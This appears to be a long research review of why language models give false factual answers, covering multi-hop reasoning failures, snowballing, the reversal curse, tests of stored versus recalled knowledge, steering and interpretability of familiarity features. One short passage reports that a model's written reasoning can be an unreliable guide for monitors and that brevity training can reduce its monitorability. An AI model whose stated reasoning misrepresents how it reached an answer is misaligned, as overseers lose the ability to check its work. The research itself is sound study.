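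Adding reasoning steps to a question still causes failures in one of the strongest models of late 2026. One question in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* asks which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in all 20 runs, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube by reference to Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's fell to 20%. The last steps were identical in all three versions, so the steps added at the start caused the extra failures. However, the comparison covered only 24 prompts, and its author calls it unsystematic.

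### Where the second step fails

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the failure inside six open models. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires going from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. To read a hidden state, they copied it into an unrelated prompt that made the model describe it in words. Lennon usually became readable in the early layers and Ono only in later ones. In most of the models, the linking name appeared later when the final answer was wrong. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, it first appeared around layer 12 for wrong answers, compared with layer 9 for correct ones.

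The researchers suspected that the second step was starting too late, in layers that no longer held the fact it needed. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the network continue from there. This produced the right answer for 32–66% of the questions that a model had got wrong. The weights and the question stayed the same, so missing facts cannot explain those errors. But the researchers counted a question as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer network has nearly 500 pairs, so some successes may have been luck.

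Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial facts, which let them control exactly what was in its training data. The model learned every fact separately, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step examples. It later solved new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in such examples, and stayed near chance on the others. Its upper layers had mostly learned to output an answer that the lower layers had already found, so they lacked a procedure for looking up another fact. When the researchers made the upper and lower layers share weights and ran the network twice, it could answer every type of two-step question.

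Larger models have a similar limit. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts they had been trained on, but could combine one invented fact with one they had already learned naturally.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute the idea that a model works through the steps of a question in order. On four-step questions, they could often read the final answer from an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer. They did not see this reversal on two-step questions, which most earlier studies had used. When a model knows each fact separately but still fails, they blame either weak recall of the later facts within the longer question or weak extraction of the answer in the deeper layers.

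The premise test can't distinguish between two possible explanations for the first row of the table. If Keane's birth year never becomes active when the question mentions only "the director", the error is a recall failure. If both facts are active and the model combines them wrongly, it is misreasoning.

### When the wrong answer comes first

A model can also state a wrong conclusion and then produce false premises to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is actually 9685. When they asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. They call it *snowballing* when a model defends an early mistake with further claims that it can recognise as false if asked about them separately.

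"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No". GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.9%. The researchers then asked each model separately about the false claims in its own explanations. GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%. All the claims in this check were false, so a habit of answering "no" would also produce a high score. Replies that gave the correct fact are stronger evidence that the model knew it. For example, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately it said he had gone to Bowdoin.

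The explanation for snowballing is that these questions take several steps to answer, but a model that starts with "Yes" or "No" has to choose before writing any of them. That word then becomes part of the input, and the most consistent continuation is a justification of it. So the false factors GPT-4 gave for 9677 are not good evidence that it couldn't do the arithmetic. Under the counterfactual test, the opening "No" caused them, because an answer that began with "Yes" would have needed no factors.

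Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Developers later trained reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write out steps before answering by default. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, note that such models can also check their work and backtrack. Writing out steps and backtracking address the problem of committing to an answer too early, which caused the errors in 2023, but a mistake in one written step can still lead to mistakes in later ones.

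Long answers carry the same risk. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive factual claims in answers from open Qwen3 models. In the eight-billion-weight model, about 29% of claims were unsupported when they followed a supported claim, and about 50% when they followed an unsupported one. A difficult subject could also produce runs of errors, so Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both kinds of claim. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because one part of an answer can be harder than another. Larger models made fewer errors at the start of an answer, but each error raised the chance of another by more than it did in smaller models.

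### Benchmarks that score the two separately

Some benchmarks apply the second half of the premise test to many questions. *FinEval-KR* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got about 7.5% of the benchmark's finance problems wrong even when the prompt supplied the necessary knowledge, and suggests that these remaining errors came from reasoning.

To separate errors of fact from errors of reasoning in science, Li, Liu and colleagues extracted general facts from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and gave them to weaker models along with the questions. They also trained copies of those models on worked mathematics, to improve reasoning without teaching any science. For Qwen2.5-7B, they measured the effect of each change on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

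| Model | No facts supplied | DeepSeek-R1's facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 47% |
| After training on mathematics | 39% | 54% |

Supplying facts helped more than training on mathematics, which suggests that lack of knowledge was the larger obstacle. But a model can benefit from being given a fact it already has. The researchers also extracted facts from the mathematics-trained model's reasoning and quizzed the original model on them. The original model got about 82% right, much the same as the mathematics-trained one. Supplying these facts still raised its score on another test, MMLU-Pro, from 59% to 64%. Supplying a fact probably also helps the model see what is relevant. An improvement alone therefore does not show that the model lacked any facts, so an investigator has to ask the model for them before supplying them.

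Other benchmarks rely on judgement. Li, Liu and colleagues made a harder set from questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little written reasoning and right with more. In a sample, people attributed 90% of the wrong answers to poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge, and an AI judge attributed 91%. The two figures could be this close even if the people and the AI disagreed about individual answers. Choosing questions this way also favours reasoning errors, so neither figure shows how common such errors are in general.

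*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) sorts questions, rather than errors, by whether they require complex reasoning. A classifier that agreed with experts 81% of the time labeled only 32.8% of the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks as requiring it. Models did worse on those questions, but this doesn't show that they reasoned badly. They may have lacked a fact they needed, just as a doctor can get a hard diagnosis wrong by not knowing about one drug.

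Studies categorize errors differently. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which tests AI agents on finding physical laws, separates prior knowledge, reasoning and execution, where execution means turning correct reasoning into working code. It found Claude Opus 4.7 relatively weaker at reasoning and GPT-5.5 more limited by prior knowledge, but this finding is based on only three to ten failures per model in each of those two categories. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025) uses four stages, starting with perception, because a model can misread a diagram. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, counts factually incorrect answers as reasoning failures, so it does not separate factual errors from reasoning errors.

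The split between factual and reasoning errors depends on the model, even when the method and questions are the same. In Liu and colleagues' data, GPT-J had all the separate facts for 34% of the multi-step questions it got wrong, while the stronger Llama 3 8B had them for 58%. As models learn more facts, a larger share of their remaining errors may come from failing to combine them.

### Can a model's own account identify the cause?

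A model's written reasoning sometimes shows where the mistake occurred. *STEMVerse* (2026) describes a physics question on which Qwen3-14B-Base correctly wrote that general relativity is not a gauge theory (a type of theory used for the other three fundamental forces). It then chose an answer that contradicted this premise, so the mistake came after the premise.

An explanation given after the answer is weaker evidence of how the model reached it. In March 2025 Anthropic reported on how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. Training text is full of such descriptions, so a model can produce one without any access to its own computation. Had the sum been wrong, the explanation might have placed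 the error in a carrying step that never took place.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, because it becomes part of the input, but it can still mislead. Zhang, Press and colleagues saw models reach right answers through invalid steps, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that written reasoning could be an unreliable guide even when a model needed it to reach the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training models to reason more briefly mostly made their written reasoning less useful for predicting their answers to related questions, though the models still acknowledged biasing influences about as often as before.

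An investigator can also test written reasoning as they would a system's log, by correcting one step and rerunning what follows. Suppose a model writes that Keane's five-year term began in 2022 and ended in 2026, and concludes that Brandt is now the director. The investigator changes 2026 to 2027 and lets the model continue from there. If the model now usually names Keane, the arithmetic mistake was a cause of the error.

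This only works for steps that a model writes down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* roughly estimates that, even without written steps, GPT-6 Astra has about a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a person 15 to 40 minutes.

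## Can rewording the question show whether the model had the fact?

When a model wrongly names Anna Brandt as director of the Harwick Museum, the premise test may not show whether the model lacks the correct name, Joseph Keane, or failed to recall it. The easiest next step is to reword the question. If some wording produces "Joseph Keane", the name was probably already in the weights. Failure to produce it is weaker evidence that the name is missing, because the investigator may not have found the right wording.

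Researchers have turned this idea into three formal tests. The tests differ in what they change between attempts and in how many right answers they require, so they can label the same error differently.

### Three rules and one error

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They sampled eight answers to each question and graded the question by the share of right answers, ignoring replies that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. If g is that grade, their definitions are:

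a model *encodes* a fact if g > 0.5 on at least one of two passage tasks

a model *knows* a fact if g > 0.5 on all four ordinary questions

The passage tasks give the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact, much as the text would have appeared in training. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about what comes next. The ordinary questions come without the passage. According to one passage, for example, the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. Two *direct* questions, worded differently, ask for the bassist, and two *reverse* questions ask for the band.

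Kim and colleagues vary the question itself. They use paraphrases that add no hints, several instructions and several settings for the randomness of the output. If a model gets the original question wrong, they label the error by what happens across all the versions:

- *semantic illusion*: at least one version gets the right answer
- *expressed uncertainty*: no version gets the right answer, and at least one gets a reply such as "I don't know"
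- *confabulation*: no version gets the right answer or an expression of uncertainty

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) first ask a model the same question six times without rewording it, once without randomness and five times with some. They treat the model as having the knowledge if all six answers are right and as lacking it if none is, and they leave out questions with one to five right answers. When all six are right, they change the text in front of the question and count any wrong answer that follows as an error despite knowledge.

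Suppose the chatbot that named Brandt writes "Joseph Keane" every time it continues an encyclopedia article about the museum. Suppose also that it answers "Anna Brandt" all six times it is asked the plain question, and "Joseph Keane" to one of ten paraphrases.

| Rule | Deciding evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | "Keane" after the article, "Brandt" without it | Encoded but not known |
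| Kim and colleagues | "Keane" for one paraphrase in ten | Semantic illusion |
| Simhi and colleagues | "Brandt" in six answers out of six | No knowledge |

Without the one successful paraphrase, Kim and colleagues would label the same error from the same model as confabulation, which they take as a sign that the knowledge is probably absent or inaccessible.

### Facts that models store but don't recall

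Calderon and colleagues also tested each model with and without *thinking*, which means writing out reasoning before the answer. This gave five possible profiles for a fact. In an *encoding failure*, the model neither encodes nor knows the fact. In a *recall failure*, it encodes the fact but does not know it even with thinking. In *direct recall*, it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking, and in *recall with thinking*, it encodes the fact but needs to think first. In *inference without encoding*, the model does not seem to encode the fact but gets it right after thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

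| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

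Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two of the strongest models in the study, encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of them (the paper's introduction gives 25–33%). On this evidence, most of these models' errors about Wikipedia facts are recall failures. Larger models mainly store more facts. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose.

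Rare facts show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking also made these models more consistently right. If it had helped only by making their answers more varied, and so giving them more chances to hit the right one, they would have become less consistent. The Gemma models were not specially trained to think, and prompting them to reason step by step made their right answers less consistent.

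"Recall failure" is a broad category in these results, because a model counts as knowing a fact only if it passes all four questions. GPT-5 can name Love and Money's bassist every time and still be counted as not knowing the fact if it cannot name the band from the bassist. The passage may also make encoding look more common than it is. Calderon and colleagues filtered out facts that seemed easy to guess, but the passage averages 116 words, which can still narrow the options. An investigator could check this with passages about events after the knowledge cutoff, where any right answer must be a guess or an inference.

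The benchmark's facts are also unusually well documented. A high encoding rate for facts from Wikipedia is weak evidence that a model encodes the name of a small museum's director, which may appear on one web page or none. The benchmark excludes facts that change over time, so its results don't measure how common stale knowledge is.

### The reversal curse

The benchmark includes questions in both directions because a model can often answer in only one. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it correctly named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given her name.

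Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text mentioned the parent first. Berglund and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3 on invented facts. One was that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and the description in the same order.

| Order in the training text | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
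| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model was trained on sentences that put the name before the description, and was then given the description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Yet models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt. The failure therefore lies in what training stores or what the model can recall, not in the logic of reversing a sentence.

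Calderon and colleagues argue that models' difficulty with reverse questions is a recall failure. Among facts that GPT-5 encoded, it could answer 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. When the questions came with four possible answers, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Thinking cut GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and can recognise an answer they cannot produce.

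But the multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. When "Love and Money" is one of the options, a model can go from the band to its bassist, using only the direction it learned, and check whether the name matches the question. Thinking could work similarly if the model writes down several bands and checks each one.

Evidence from inside models also suggests that they may store the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding words in a sentence and making the model fill them in. When training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where the researchers could run this check. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and a probe found no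 distinctive link between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the models store two entries rather than one fact that works both ways. Their probe could detect only simple, linear patterns, and their largest model had four billion weights, so the finding may not hold for a model like GPT-5.

If a fact has two entries, one for each direction, a model that has learned only one lacks something it needs to answer the reverse question, and more training text could supply it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversal tasks. The counterfactual test therefore allows two causes for the same error, because training text in the other order would have prevented it, and thinking, with no change to the weights, often would have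 too.

### What permission to say "I don't know" changes

Kim and colleagues applied their labels to errors by two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other factual questions. They began with three instructions to give a short answer, then added a fourth to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Label | Three answer-only instructions | With permission to say "I don't know" |
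|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The models may still give those false answers despite the fall from 36% to 4%. One "I don't know" in any version changes the label from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, even if the model confidently answers "Anna Brandt" to every other version. A user who does not offer the option to say "I don't know" may therefore still get the false answer. The result does suggest that the models would give few of these false answers every time, whatever the instructions.

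The rules also make a right answer to any version of the question take priority over an expression of uncertainty. Under the formal definition, a model that replies "I don't know" to the original question therefore has a semantic illusion if it answers some paraphrase correctly. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' own definition of a hallucination as a confident error.

To see whether other researchers make these distinctions, they also audited 91 text-based papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, while 40% counted any factual error. About 15% passed the audit's first filters and concluded that models needed outside knowledge or retraining. Roughly three-quarters of those had never checked whether a different prompt would remove the errors. In the survey of 24 first authors,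 23 said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

The 62% figure for semantic illusions suggests that rewording has a very large effect, but Calderon and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They compared formal and conversational wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in any of them.

The two results are compatible. Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates, and a new wording can correct some answers and spoil others without changing the total. They also required a majority of right answers, while Kim and colleagues required only one across all versions. For half of its semantic illusions, Gemma gave a right answer on no more than about 17% of paraphrases; for Llama, the figure was about 13%. Trying many rewordings therefore often produces at least one right answer, but a user who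 rewords a question once should not expect a better answer.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

In a 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues started instead with questions that a model reliably gets right. Llama 3.1 8B answered six times out of six that the national animal of Greenland is the polar bear. When the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", the model answered "Arctic fox". The instruction may not have caused the change, because the new prompt also contained one example question instead of three. Either way, the wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacked the fact.

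Simhi and colleagues tried several kinds of opening text on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Some asked for truthful answers, some imitated a particular kind of person, and some told a typo-filled story about a weak student taking a hard test. The harshest put false answers to other questions before the real question. With these openings, the models gave wrong answers to 4–24% of the questions they had previously got right six times, depending on the model, dataset and text.

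A further instruction to be factual and precise, "regardless of any issues in the text", corrected 9–51% of these errors, but only about 1–3% of the errors on questions where the model had been wrong all six times. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had selected the first group on the basis that a different prompt got the right answer. It is therefore unsurprising that another change of prompt often restored the right answer.

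A better check would leave the prompt unchanged. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used *steering*, which alters a model's hidden states while it answers. They averaged the hidden states that accompanied false answers and, separately, those that accompanied right answers. They then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the hidden states as the model answered new questions. Steering supplies no facts about those questions, so it should help only if the model already has the right answer stored.

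Steering corrected up to 22% of errors where the six-answer test had detected knowledge of the fact, and under 8% where it had not. The gap appeared in all three models and with every type of opening text, which is good evidence that the test separates two kinds of error.

Steering is much weaker evidence about a single error. Suppose an investigator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a fact, and steering corrects 20% of errors in the first case and 6% in the second. A successful correction raises the probability that the model has the fact from 50% to 77%. A failed one lowers it only to 46%, because steering usually fails in both cases. Some of the few corrections in the "no knowledge" group may be luck, but others probably involve facts that the model had stored and failed to give six times in a row.

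*HACK* adds a second axis, the model's certainty.

| | Model has the right fact | Model lacks the right fact |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Certainty misalignment | Uninformed guess |
| Low certainty | Hesitation | Informed hedging |

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between that token and the next most probable one, and how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning. Of the errors that models made despite having the correct answer, between 9% and 43% were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. A model's certainty in a false answer is therefore not good evidence that it lacked the true one.

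These errors also recurred across prompts more than chance would predict. On one dataset, the high-certainty errors from two different prompts overlapped by 13–41% on average, compared with 4–14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The high-certainty errors are probably not just noise, although the researchers induced them with specially written prompts, and errors in ordinary use may have other triggers.

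Certainty in this sense differs from confidence as Kim and colleagues define it, which concerns wording. A model can state "Anna Brandt" without qualification when the name had a probability of only 30%. Kim and colleagues would call that a confident error, and *HACK* could class it as hesitation. *HACK* also describes errors a model makes despite having the knowledge as "dishonest", but the six-answer test shows only that the model could give the right answer under another prompt.

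### Lucky guesses and untried wordings

Each of these tests can count a lucky guess as knowledge, or miss a fact the model has because no attempt happened to bring it out. Requiring more right answers makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

Kim and colleagues' rule is the most vulnerable to lucky guesses, because one right answer is enough. Suppose a model has no information about a birthday and picks a date at random each time. Over ten paraphrases, it has a 2.7% chance of hitting the right date at least once. Their full test combined 30 paraphrases with three instructions and five randomness settings, which makes 450 versions. If every version produced a fresh guess, the chance would be 71%. Real guesses are less independent, since some settings have little or no randomness, and this lowers the chance. But many questions have far fewer than 365 plausible answers,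 which raises it. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases made the right answer no more probable on average, which rules out hints in the wording but not lucky guesses.

An investigator can use the wrong answers to estimate how likely it is that the right ones were lucky guesses. If 30 paraphrases produce "Joseph Keane" twice and eight other names about as often, the two right answers are weak evidence that the model had stored his name. If they produce "Joseph Keane" five times and "Anna Brandt" 25 times, guessing is a poor explanation for the right answers, because a model without the fact would be unlikely to repeatedly give the one right name out of hundreds of possible names.

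Adding paraphrases can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never back, since later failures don't cancel a right answer. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of errors where the model can't reach the knowledge. They recommend about ten paraphrases, because the resulting labels agree well with those from all 30 (Cohen's kappa of about 0.8). But this shows only that more paraphrases of the same kind would change few labels. A different kind of prompt, such as the passage in WikiProfile, might still get the model to state the fact.

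Ten attempts can also all miss the right answer by chance. For semantic illusions, the median share of paraphrases that get the right answer is 13–17% across the two models. At that rate, ten independent attempts will all fail 16–25% of the time, and the error will look like a confabulation. Six attempts, the number in Simhi and colleagues' test, will all fail 33–43% of the time. That figure would probably be higher if all six used the same wording, because that wording might never work.

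It can also be unclear whether a reworded question is still the same question. Zhao and colleagues improved Llama 2's answers to questions about the present by adding a date and some examples. If "as of 2026" only states what the user already meant, a right answer to the reworded question means the original error was a semantic illusion. If the date is a hint, a right answer isn't evidence of that.

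### What "missing" leaves unsorted

Even a perfect test of whether the model had the right fact would not identify the cause of a false answer. If no wording brings out "Joseph Keane", Brandt's name may still be a fabrication, an inherited error or stale knowledge. All three count as confabulations under Kim and colleagues' rule and as a lack of knowledge under Simhi and colleagues' rule. *HACK* acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a confident error without knowledge may come from memorised false information or from fabrication.

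The wrong answers contain evidence that these labels omit. If the question is repeated, ten different names suggest fabrication, while the same name every time suggests stale knowledge or an inherited error. Repetition doesn't prove this, because a model can also give the same plausible invention each time, especially if the software always picks the most probable token.

A right answer to one of the paraphrases suggests that the model had stored Keane's name but, again, doesn't show why it gave Brandt's. The error would then be a recall failure, possibly with stale knowledge or an inherited error as a further cause.

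## Can a model's internal activity reveal the kind of error?

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the cause of a wrong answer in the computation that produced it. If recalling a name involves different activity from inventing one, the hidden states might show which happened.

### How a model recalls a fact

The best-studied case is a simple sentence for the model to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Geva and colleagues described three steps in 2023:

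1. In the early layers, the network adds information about Obama to the hidden state of his name.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last word of the prompt, "of".
3. In the upper layers, the network extracts the detail that the sentence calls for, "Honolulu", and makes it the most probable next word.

The same steps can produce a false answer. "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text, partly because Obama taught law there. That association helps a model correctly complete a sentence about where he taught, but it can also make the model give Chicago as his birthplace. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that the hidden states look much the same in both cases, because the model is drawing on the same stored association. (Their own example of a true answer, that Obama studied in Chicago,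 is wrong. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

### Cutting off the subject

To test this, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences built from Wikidata. When a model completed one wrongly, they ran it again with attention to the subject blocked, so that information about the subject (Obama, for example) could not reach the end of the prompt. They then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

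Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, a model with only two possible answers might give "Chicago" a probability of 90%. If blocking the subject lowers this to 50%, the divergence is about 0.15. If it lowers it to 10%, the divergence is about 0.53.

The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as their threshold. They call any factually incorrect answer a "hallucination", which is "associated" if its divergence is above the threshold and "unassociated" otherwise.

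| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors therefore made up about 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. The threshold is strict. It is an average, so some correct answers also fall below it, and an "unassociated" error may depend on the subject as much as those answers do.

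Associated errors were much more common for well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. For Llama, associated errors were about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. A model's training data probably contains little about an obscure subject, so the model has few associations to draw on.

They then tested whether common detection methods could tell each type of error from correct answers. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

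| Signal | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

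The first three signals come from trained probes. The other two, which need no training, did no better than guessing on associated errors, so the models gave those wrong answers about as much probability as correct ones.

Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues chose the labels, as they acknowledge. They labelled errors as associated when blocking attention affected them as strongly as the average correct answer, so attention should look similar in both groups. As independent evidence, they point out that corrupting the hidden states of the subject or the last word also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. But corrupting the subject's hidden state interrupts the same flow of information as blocking attention from it, so this check is only partly independent. The link with popularity is better evidence because popularity played no part in the labelling.

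Associated errors can come from more than one of the five causes. If "Harwick Museum" strongly activates Brandt's name, the model may have read a mistaken article (inherited error) or an old staff list (stale knowledge). It may also have read many true sentences about Brandt as deputy director and used the wrong association. Unassociated errors are closer to fabrication, since the name the model produces depends little on the museum.

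### Familiar names

Some of a model's internal activity seems to affect whether it acknowledges having nothing stored about a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a small number of active "features" from a very large set. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

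Some features were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and another to the non-existent *20 Angry Men*. The features that worked across all four categories were mainly in the middle layers. As a further check, the researchers tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The "unknown" features were active more often for these, and the "known" features less often.

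Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features' strength while the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent a birth date, 1 August 1994, for a fictional player called Wilson Brown. Preventing the model from representing the "unknown" feature reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

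The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the subject's name in the parts of the network that extract facts about it. An unfamiliar name may therefore both weaken the second step of recall and make a refusal more likely. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that less information flows from the subject in unassociated errors.

In March 2025 Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "can't answer" seemed to be active by default when a user asked a question, and features for familiar subjects suppressed them. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

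When the researchers strengthened the familiarity features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, so the account is incomplete. The researchers tested individual prompts, often with very large changes to the features, and their results don't show how often the mechanism causes false answers.

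One experiment did examine a false answer that the model gave without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Familiarity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

Under the counterfactual test, the familiarity signal helped cause the model to give a title at all. It doesn't explain why the model chose that title, which probably came from an association between Karpathy and deep learning. Similarly, a model might name a director of the Harwick Museum because the museum is familiar, even if it has stored no information that identifies the director.

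Familiarity doesn't guarantee that a stored fact is right either. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the model, working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the familiarity features still affected its answers, even though the stored fact was wrong.

### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of false answers in individual neurons, the small computing units inside each layer. They define hallucinations as plausible outputs that are inaccurate or lack supporting evidence. They asked six models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly rather than declining. They then trained a classifier to detect the wrong answers using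 as few neurons as possible.

The classifiers used between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. Gao and colleagues call these neurons "H-Neurons". On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about made-up things, where any specific answer is a fabrication, the classifier for Llama 3.3 70B was right 96.7% of the time, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43.1% of the time, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

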